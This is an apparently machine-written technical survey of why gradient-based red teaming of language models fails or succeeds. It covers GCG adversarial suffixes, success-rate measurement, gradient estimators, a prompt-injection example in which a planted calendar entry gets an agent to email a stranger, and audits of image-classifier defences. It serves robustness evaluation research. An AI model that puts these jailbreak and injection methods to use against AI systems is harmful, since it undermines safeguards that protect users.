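# When gradient-based red teaming fails: weak attacks or robust models?

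## How gradient-based red teaming works

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave, in order to measure or fix its weaknesses. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview for organisations that build on language models, recommends red teaming before a product launches. People can search by hand or use programs, many of which follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes some measured quantity fastest. Gradient-based search came from work on image classifiers, where it took little compute and found failures far more reliably than people did. It has worked less consistently on language models, and when it finds no failures, it is often unclear whether the model was robust or the search was weak.

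### Attackers, access and the success rate

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the developer has trained the model to withhold. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent reads while it works. An agent is a language model that calls tools, reads the results and continues until a task is done. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) traces the danger to how software passes input to the agent. System instructions, the user's request and the text of a retrieved email all reach the model as one sequence, distinguished only by marker tokens.

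A gradient search requires white-box access, which means that the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the probabilities behind an output or only the final text. To use a gradient search against a closed commercial model, the attacker has to run it on an open model and hope that the result also works on the closed one.

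Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack produces the unwanted behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test case is normally a goal, such as one harmful request, so the rate depends on how many attempts per goal the tester allows. The paper examines a published comparison in which GCG, the gradient method described below, scored 31% and a rival method 89% on the same Llama 2 model. GCG got one answer per request, while the rival got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one to be judged. A request with a 1% chance of yielding a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of yielding at least one in 392 tries.

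The judge, the model or program that decides whether an output counts as a success, adds its own errors. If a share α of the outputs are real successes, and the judge passes a share T of those and a share F of the failures, the expected ASR is Tα + F(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly passed failures on the first system and mostly rejected successes on the second.

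### How GCG searches

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard gradient search for language models, for jailbreaks. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually reads as gibberish. Tokens are the words and word fragments in a model's fixed vocabulary. The model assigns each token a probability of coming next, given the text so far.

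To improve a suffix, a program needs a number that falls as the suffix gets better. That number is the loss. Zou and colleagues choose a target phrase, an opening in which the model agrees to the request, and define the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its reply with it:

$$L(x) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

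Here x is the whole input, including the suffix, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the target phrase. The loss is zero if the model is certain to open with the phrase, and about 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred. To compute the loss, the program feeds in the phrase and reads off the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. The probabilities are all computed with differentiable arithmetic.

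Gradients are easier to use on images, because a program can adjust pixels slightly and take many small steps along the gradient. In text, it can only replace one token with another. GCG therefore treats each token as if it could vary continuously and uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if that token were swapped for any other in the vocabulary. These estimates may be wrong because a swap is a large change, so GCG uses them only to shortlist replacements. It then computes the true loss for a random selection from the shortlist and keeps the best candidate.

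In the 2023 experiments, each GCG run took 500 steps to produce a 20-token suffix and tried 512 candidates per step, for a total of 256,000 model evaluations. When the goal was to make a model output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with the open model Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older and very similar method that considers swaps at only one position per step, succeeded on 25% and 3% with the same number of evaluations. A single GCG suffix also worked on 98% of 100 harmful requests not used in the search with Vicuna, and on 84% with Llama-2.

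### An opening phrase in place of harm

A red team wants to know whether the model gives harmful help, and the probability of the opening phrase is only a surrogate for that. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that starts by agreeing will probably go on to comply. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's real objective as the combined probability of every harmful reply to the request, which can't be computed because there are too many such replies. The surrogate instead adds up the probabilities of all replies that start with the phrase. Some of those are harmless, because the model may stop after the opening sentence, wander off the subject or turn the request into a joke.

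Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 GCG results from four models by hand and found a failure rate of about 90% on each model. As the loss fell, the models refused outright less often but gave more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. They also forced the phrase directly into the model's reply, which brings the loss to zero without any search, but the success rate still did not rise much.

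The stock phrase also made the search harder than necessary because it did not match how some models usually begin their responses. Selecting target phrases for each model raised GCG's success rate on the same Llama-3 model from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when the search could generate the whole prompt.

### How GCG stands in 2025 and 2026

Early GCG studies often judged success by string matching. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes the list it used, taken from Zou and colleagues, of about thirty apologies, refusals and words such as "illegal". An attack counts as a failure if the reply contains any of these strings and as a success if it contains none, even if the reply is useless.

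Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, made it clearer how much this inflates the numbers by scoring GCG attacks both by string matching and with GPT-4o as judge. On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by string matching and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. A variant of GCG that adds randomness to the search raised the string-matching score on the Llama model to 73.6%, while the GPT-4o score stayed within its error bars.

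The same study reports an ASR of only 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with AdvBench, the set of harmful requests from the 2023 paper, and 12.3% with coding requests. Only GPT-4o judged these responses, because the model rarely gives stock refusals and string matching therefore failed. Tan and colleagues take the decline from small to large models as a sign of greater robustness. They argue that a larger model's loss has a more complicated shape, which makes good suffixes harder to find. But GCG could then fail even if many successful suffixes exist. Their search was also small, at 200 steps with 100 candidates each, less than a twelfth of the evaluations in the original set-up. The three models also differ in maker and training, so size may not explain the decline. The 4.0% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-OSS-20B is robust.

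GCG's reported success rates vary widely even on the same model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published rates of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench. It attributes the variation mostly to the randomness of the method.

GCG remains the reference point. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than thirty descendants of GCG and compares 33 existing methods, with equal computation, on making a model output random tokens. GCG ranks eighth, with an average loss of 4.43, compared with 3.23 for the best method. Tuning its settings automatically lowers its loss to 3.26, so much of the gap came from the default settings. Variants designed by AI agents reach losses as low as 1.85. The ranking covers only optimization, because the comparison leaves out the jailbreak-specific parts of each method.

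Researchers are still working on the search. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, argue that GCG follows one greedy path too far, and they get higher success rates in less time with many short runs. The surrogate objective has changed less. According to *ECHO* (2026), most of these methods still optimize for signs of compliance and ignore the harmfulness of the full reply. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the suffix with the lowest loss may fail to produce a jailbreak.

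Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call discrete optimization over prompts "extremely inefficient and close to random search", and Nasr and colleagues advise evaluators to prefer attacks that work on the text directly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that automated attacks typically have success rates well below 100% even on models with no defence. This helps calibrate results, since a rate of, say, 60% may be what GCG achieves against an undefended model.

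### One request, from prompt to verdict

So far the target has been a model that answers in text, and GCG could compute its loss without having the model generate a response. A case adapted from Hofer and colleagues shows what changes in a working system. A user asks an assistant who else is coming to an event. The assistant checks the calendar, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email a stranger. The attacker wants to know how to alter the planted text so that the assistant sends the email.

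The model's first output probabilities are differentiable with respect to the planted text. The model then usually generates text by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, and this step is not differentiable. A small change to the input shifts the probabilities slightly, but the drawn token either stays the same or switches to another, which may change everything after it. GCG avoids this problem by using the gradient of a fixed phrase's probability, though the model may never write that phrase.

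If the assistant runs on a diffusion language model, it starts from masked text and fills it in over many denoising steps, rather than writing from left to right. A derivative would have to pass through a long chain of choices about which tokens to fix and when. GCG's loss also no longer gives the probability of the target phrase, because it sums terms that each condition a token on the ones before it.

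The derivative can't be computed through the tool call, because software outside the neural network reads what the model has written, checks the arguments and either sends the email or rejects the call. Hofer and colleagues could have used the exact text of the call as GCG's target, but that text is long and one wrong character makes the call fail. They instead used a sentence in which the agent announces the action. This worked better in their tests, although an agent can say it is sending an email without sending it.

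The tool's result returns to the model as new input, the agent chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The planted text influences each round through all the random draws and software in between, so a gradient taken at the agent's first reply carries little information about its fourth. In AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Hofer and colleagues used, a program checks at the end whether the email was sent. The result is either yes or no, which provides no gradient. Estimators can approximate a gradient across some of these non-differentiable steps, but they introduce noise or bias.

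### The best attack found is a lower bound

Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, the threat model being the stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and means. Write s(a) for the true success rate of attack a. The system's vulnerability is the supremum, the least upper limit, of s(a) over all of A. An evaluation tries some of these attacks and reports the best one it found, a*. Hence

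$$s(a^{*}) \le \sup_{a \in A} s(a)$$

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made this argument for image classifiers. Any attack gives a lower bound on the true risk, and they call the difference between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack. They write that without knowing this difference, one cannot tell whether good scores reflect "strong defenses or weak attacks". Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, extend the argument to language models and add that brute-force search cannot eliminate the difference, because there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

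The inequality gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. A measured rate of 80% shows that the system is at least about that vulnerable, provided the judge is right. An overly generous judge can push the measured rate above the true supremum, so the results of Tan and colleagues matter here too. A measured rate of zero is compatible with any level of vulnerability. A null result, in which the attack seldom or never succeeds, can therefore mean either that successful inputs are absent or very rare, or that they exist and the search missed them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because it is a claim about every attack, including those nobody has tried.

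Low success rates in GCG's history have several times reflected a weak attack rather than a robust model. One example is GCG's 16% success rate on Llama-3, which rose with better target phrases. In the 2023 study, one of the researchers reworded by hand the requests on which GCG had failed against GPT-3.5, with 30 seconds for each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. In *Claudini*, the best existing method reached 47.5% against an OpenAI safety filter, and a variant designed by an AI agent reached 80%.

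A null result can still be evidence that a model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a failed attack should change a reader's opinion. Let q₁ be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptably safe. Each independent failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If q₁ is 0.001 and q₀ is 0.0005, 520 failures only multiply the odds by 0.77. When backpropagation stops before it reaches the attacker's text, a gradient search may fail almost as often on an unsafe model as on a safe one. The ratio is then close to one, so repeating the search adds little evidence.

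## Why gradients can be missing, noisy or misleading

GCG optimizes the probability of an opening phrase. An attacker would rather optimize the harmfulness of the whole reply, and Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, write that objective as an expected score:

$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big]=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

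Here x is the prompt, y is a reply the model samples, and R(y) is the judge's score, from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. If the judge gives only scores of 0 or 1 and makes no mistakes, J(x) is the probability that the model's reply to x is harmful.

Only part of this formula is differentiable. For a given reply y, a program can differentiate p(y | x) with respect to x if it treats tokens as continuous, as GCG does. It usually can't differentiate R, because the judge reads finished text or checks whether an email was sent. It also can't differentiate the random draw of y. The average score over all replies is still a smooth function of x, since x changes only the probabilities, not the scores. But nobody can calculate that average by adding up every reply, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ replies of 100 tokens. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded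 Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) proves that calculating such a probability exactly, even for one prompt, is in general at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

J is smooth because replies are sampled. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, each prompt has a single reply and J becomes a step function, whose derivative is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that most attacks are nevertheless scored on one greedy reply, which overstates robustness. For example, a prompt that produces a harmful reply in 30% of samples scores zero if the greedy reply is a refusal.

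A gradient search for harmful prompts can go wrong in four ways:

- No derivative exists, because a random draw or ordinary software stands between the prompt and the score.
- The estimate of the derivative is too noisy or inaccurate to follow.
- The derivative is correct but belongs to a different objective.
- The objective is almost flat, because success is rare everywhere near the starting prompt.

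*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) has a similar list for image classifiers: missing or incorrect gradients, gradients that depend on randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. The list omits badly chosen objectives and rare success, which both matter a great deal for language models.

### Estimating the gradient from sampled replies

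The gradient of J can be estimated without differentiating the judge or the random draw. The method is called the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, and Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, give the derivation. Since R does not depend on x, the derivative applies only to the probabilities:

$$\nabla J(x)=\sum_{y}R(y)\,\nabla p(y\mid x)$$

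This sum is not an average over replies, so sampling can't estimate it yet. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, which means that ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla J(x)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

which is an average, and m sampled replies can estimate it:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R(y_i)\,\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x)$$

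For each reply, the program calculates the gradient of the reply's log-probability, as GCG does for its target opening phrase, and multiplies it by the judge's score. The judge only has to return a number. The resulting estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. GCG's usual objective is the special case in which the target phrase is the only sample and has a score of 1.

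Individual estimates can still be far off. If one reply gives an estimate with standard deviation σ, the average of m independent replies has a standard error of σ/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many replies. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every score can reduce σ. This adds no bias, because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log p zero. Geisler and colleagues use the mean score of the other replies in the batch, so the search moves towards replies that are more harmful than average and away from the rest. The variance of REINFORCE tends to be prohibitive without careful corrections of this kind, according to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020).

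Generating the replies is also expensive, so Geisler and colleagues use at most four per step and cut them off at 128 tokens.

### When almost every sample fails

Suppose the current prompt succeeds once in a thousand replies, and the judge scores each reply 0 or 1. The chance that a batch of 100 replies contains no success is

$$(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 0.90$$

In nine batches out of ten, every score is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero too. Subtracting the batch mean doesn't help, because the mean is also zero. The estimator is still unbiased, since the large estimate from the tenth batch makes up for the zeros, but a search can make little progress when the estimate is usually zero. It takes about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

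The true gradient is small as well, because it equals J(x) ∇log J(x) and so shrinks with the success rate. Suppose one token swap would double the rate from 0.001 to 0.002. The attacker would need about 12,000 replies to each version of the prompt for that difference to be twice its standard error. Comparing GCG's 512 candidates with that many replies each would take about six million replies per step.

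Feng and Stiller observed a related problem in an experiment without gradients. They planted fictitious secrets in two open models, trained the models to refuse to reveal them, and then ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret. At least one prompt leaked the secret in 30 of the 48 combinations of secret and model version. Choosing 256 prompts at random would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those 30. They also tried a search that favoured prompt components that had leaked before, so it could learn from leaks only after it had found one. This search typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random choice, but it missed every leak in 43% of the leaking combinations.

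A judge that gives partial credit provides a signal earlier, as long as the intermediate scores lead towards harm. Geisler and colleagues also raise the baseline slightly, so that a batch of harmless replies pushes the search away from all of them. Because this doesn't show where the harmful replies are, they also add the stock opening phrase to the batch, along with the most likely harmful reply from earlier in the run, if there is one. These additions raised success rates, but they make the estimate biased because the batch no longer represents what the model would say.

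### Blending tokens to get a derivative

Another approach replaces the random draw with something smooth. A program can sample a token by adding a particular kind of random noise, called Gumbel noise, to every token's log-probability and picking the highest total. The method in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) replaces the pick with a set of weights:

$$w=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log p+g}{\tau}\right)$$

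Here p holds the next-token probabilities, g is the noise and τ is a temperature. The method feeds a language model a weighted blend of all the tokens instead of a single token. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token.

This kind of substitution is called a continuous relaxation. Its gradient is exact on average for the blended system but biased for the real one. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) reports that lower temperatures tend to reduce the bias but increase the variance.

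Straight-through estimators keep the real token when the model runs forward and use a smooth substitute only when calculating the gradient. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) describes them as needing little compute and having low variance, but biased. In a test on a small generative model, the standard deviation was 2.7 for the straight-through estimator and 7.4 for ReinMax, a method designed to reduce its bias. A straight-through estimator can also use a Gumbel-softmax blend as the smooth substitute. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a study of image generators, proves under its assumptions that some bias then remains even as the temperature approaches zero.

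Averaging m gradient samples divides the noise by √m but leaves any bias unchanged, so taking many samples may only produce a precise estimate of the wrong direction. Biased gradients can still be good enough for a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues broke several image-classifier defences using approximate derivatives, and averaged over the random draws where a defence was randomized.

Relaxations are harder to apply to a chatbot or an agent. The score must be differentiable. A neural judge may meet this requirement, but a check for whether the agent sent an email does not. In a 100-token reply, each blend of tokens also feeds into the next, and the model was not trained on such blends, so errors can build up along the reply.

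### Correct derivatives of the wrong objective

GCG avoids these problems because the derivative of its target phrase's probability is exact, but the phrase is only a surrogate for a harmful reply. In one example from Geisler and colleagues, GCG found a suffix that gave the target phrase a probability of over 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, and the model still completed the reply harmlessly. They call such an objective inconsistent because improving it does not reliably make the attack stronger, so even a perfect optimizer could fail.

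*Don't Say No* (2024) ran GCG for 500 steps and measured the success rates of suffixes from different steps. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful one. The paper's explanation is that the loss may be concentrated in the first few tokens, which determine whether the model agrees or refuses. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 1% to a 20-token target phrase, GCG's loss is the same however that probability is spread across the tokens. If every token has a probability of 79%, the reply will probably start with the first word of the phrase and may go on to agree in slightly different words. If the first token has a probability of 1% and the rest are certain, the reply will almost always start some other way, often with a refusal.

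### Token gradients and token swaps

Even for its own loss, GCG predicts the effects of token swaps poorly. Each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the model. If position i holds a token with embedding eᵢ, the predicted loss after swapping in token v is

$$L(v)\approx L+\nabla_{e_i}L^{\top}(e_v-e_i)$$

This straight-line extrapolation is unreliable when the new token's embedding is far from the current one. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) attributes GCG's failures on complex targets and heavily defended models to this error. *TAO-Attack* (2026) adds that the formula mixes direction with distance, so a distant token can outrank a nearby one that lies in a better direction.

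*Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of candidate tokens with their actual ranking by loss. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Adding a penalty on distant tokens raised it to 0.285. *ADAPT* (2026) used GCG to find text that activates particular features inside a language model. The token swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the top ranks occasionally contained exceptionally good ones.

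This error is deterministic, though it is often called noise. Recomputing the gradient gives the same result, so averaging doesn't help. GCG still works because it computes the true loss of its candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this check to replace the gradient with an approximation that takes less compute. Turbal and colleagues use a diffusion language model instead of the gradient to propose tokens, and they report that their attack had the highest success rate of those they compared. A poor gradient mostly wastes candidates, so it probably does the most harm in small searches, such as the one Tan and colleagues ran on GPT-OSS-20B.

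### Gradients through long loops

An agent's actions and a diffusion model's denoising steps form a chain in which each state depends on the one before. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain what happens to derivatives in such chains. By the chain rule, the effect of the initial state s₀ on the state after 64 steps is a product of 64 Jacobians, which are matrices of partial derivatives:

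$$\frac{\partial s_{64}}{\partial s_0}=\frac{\partial s_{64}}{\partial s_{63}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{63}}{\partial s_{62}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial s_0}$$

If each factor were a single number, 0.9, the product would be 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.001, and the gradient would nearly vanish. If each were 1.1, the product would be about 446, and the gradient would explode. Real Jacobians can shrink some directions and stretch others, so both problems can occur in the same system. An exploding gradient may be mathematically correct but useless, because it describes only changes far smaller than a token swap. The product is also defined only if every factor exists, which for agents and diffusion language models is true only after a relaxation has replaced the discrete choices.

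Metz and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot whose controller acted partly at random. Averaged over the randomness, the loss looked smooth, but the variance of its gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. If the noise grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, after 64 steps it takes about 200,000 times as many samples to average it back down. Gradients through the full 400 steps never produced a useful controller, despite extensive tuning. Cutting the chain into shorter pieces worked, but only for a narrow range of lengths, and it removes long-range effects from the gradient. The attacker in the earlier calendar example wants a long-range effect, because the agent reads the planted text in one round and sends the email in a later one.

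Gradients can also be inaccurate when a chain of steps converges to a fixed result. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) shows that the error in the derivative of such a chain may at first grow with the number of steps, even while the result improves.

Calculating the gradient also requires the intermediate results of every step, so storing them all for 64 steps takes about 64 times the memory of one step. Checkpointing reduces this to about √64 = 8 times by storing only some results and recomputing the others.

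REINFORCE avoids the long product because the log-probability of a whole run is the sum of the log-probabilities of the model's outputs. The software in between adds nothing to the gradient as long as it passes on the attacker's text unaltered. But REINFORCE has the sampling noise described above, which makes rare successes just as hard to find.

### Searching without gradients

A gradient-free search submits inputs and compares their scores. It doesn't need derivatives or stored intermediate results, and it works with black-box access. Metz and colleagues recommend gradient-free methods for unstable systems, where these methods can estimate the same gradient with less variance.

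Gradient-free attacks need more queries. In theory, estimating a gradient from scores alone multiplies the number of queries by the number of dimensions. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 640,000 possible single-token swaps. GCG ranks all of them, however badly, in one gradient calculation, while a gradient-free search must test them individually or choose among them some other way.

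A flat objective is a problem for this kind of search too. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) constructs a task in which an algorithm must generate a binary string of length D that satisfies a constraint, and can learn about the model only by querying it. Any algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) queries on average, which is more than 500,000 for 20 bits and about 550 billion for 40. This is a worst case, but people who attack real chatbots know a lot about which wordings tend to work.

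### Whether hardness results show more

Any of these difficulties can make a particular search fail even when a successful input exists. Feng and Stiller could check for this with some of their planted secrets by running the full set of 4,096 prompts. An automated search of 256 queries had failed to extract 15 of these secrets, but ten of the 15 leaked in the full run. The search and the full run used different kinds of prompts, so the search budget may not be the only reason the search missed those ten.

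Finding an adversarial prompt can be hard for any search method, not only those that use gradients. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether some prompt of limited length brings a model's loss on given answers below a threshold is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The proof builds a transformer that encodes a logical puzzle, so it shows that some transformers are hard to attack but doesn't establish that any particular chatbot is. GCG's results on Vicuna show that a real model can be easy to attack.

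Computational hardness also makes it difficult for defenders to prove a model safe. Feng and Stiller prove that, for models without randomness, deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. Some safe models therefore have no short, quickly checkable proof of safety, unless NP equals co-NP, which is widely believed to be false. Certification is harder still when the model samples its replies and the certificate must bound the exact probability of a leak. Certification is tractable for some simplified attention models, but in one of their constructions, adding a second layer of global attention makes it hard again.

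*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to using hardness as a defense. It constructs a classification task in which every input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters an input would have to forge a new signature, which no efficient algorithm can do under standard cryptographic assumptions. The classifier is therefore robust to all efficient attackers, including those who don't use gradients. Successful adversarial inputs still exist, and an attacker with unlimited computation could find them. The paper leaves open whether anything similar is possible for practical tasks such as image recognition.

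A malicious developer could also use cryptography to hide a weakness from evaluators. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows how to build a classifier that a slight change to any input can cause to fail, but that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, so an evaluator would get the same null result on both.

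## Audits of image-classifier defences

The longest record of overturned null results comes from image classifiers. Designers of defences have repeatedly reported that gradient attacks mostly failed, and other researchers have then broken those defences with better attacks.

The attacker may change each colour value in an image slightly, often by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and succeeds if the classifier then mislabels the image. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back within the limit after each one. Uesato and colleagues used it to reduce an undefended classifier's robust accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photos.

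### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. There were nine, including one that proposed a way to detect attacked images rather than a full defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which make gradient attacks fail although successful inputs exist. The audit distinguishes three types:

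- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros that shows which thresholds it exceeds. A tiny change in colour usually crosses no threshold, so the derivative is zero.
- Stochastic gradients differ from run to run because the defence is random. One defence resized and padded each image by random amounts.
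- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to search step by step for a more typical image close to the one it receives.

For shattered gradients, the audit introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The program runs the real defence forwards, but uses a smooth stand-in for the troublesome part when it calculates the gradient. Suppose a defence g cleans the image before the classifier f sees it. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of g is roughly that of a function that changes nothing. This gives

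$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The program cleans the current image x̂, takes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses it to update the uncleaned one. This is a straight-through estimator applied to a defence. Using the stand-in for the cleaning step on the forward pass as well worked far worse or not at all.

For stochastic gradients, the audit used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over the randomness. If t is a random transformation of the image,

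$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The image does not affect which transformation the defence draws, so the gradient of the average over transformations equals the average of the gradients for each transformation. An attack can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling transformations at each step. For one defence, ten samples per step were enough.

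The table shows robust accuracy after the audit. The datasets and the limits on the attacker differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Method | Gradient problem | Attack that worked best | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | Shattered | High-confidence attack that ignores the detector | 5% |
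| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | Iterative gradient attack | 15% |

Random resizing had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under attack, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Such an attack, using EOT, reduced accuracy to zero, even when the audit counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

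Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues first used reparameterization, which searches directly over the network's outputs to avoid differentiating through the defence's own search loop. This always found images that would fool a perfect version of the defence, but the real version is imperfect and altered those images enough to make the attack fail. They then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

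For two of the methods, the audit could not push accuracy below what the designers had reported. Both train the classifier on attacked images. Even so, adversarial training left more than half the images open to attack.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. The designers reported 80% accuracy under attack for the combination, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. They had trained it against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. In the designers' own tests, images made to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, although an attacker with less information should not do better. Athalye and colleagues listed this kind of inconsistency among five warning signs.

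### A check without gradients

Uesato and colleagues attacked several of the same defences in 2018 with a gradient-free method called SPSA. It nudges the whole image in a random direction v, whose entries are all +1 or −1, then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\delta v_i)-L(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 10%, close to the 9% from BPDA, even though the two methods approximate the gradient in unrelated ways.

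Some defences could be broken with standard attacks. One passed each image through a neural network that removed suspicious patterns, and it had won a competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. Its designers had tested it with images optimized against the classifier alone, and in a replication of that test its accuracy was 75%. Because the denoising network was fully differentiable, Uesato and colleagues could run PGD on the whole system, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

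On an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) made the same comparison on a stronger adversarially trained model and reported accuracy of 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. These results are better evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack alone, because broken gradients would not have stopped SPSA. They are not conclusive, because both methods start near the original image and could miss the same successful inputs.

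### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

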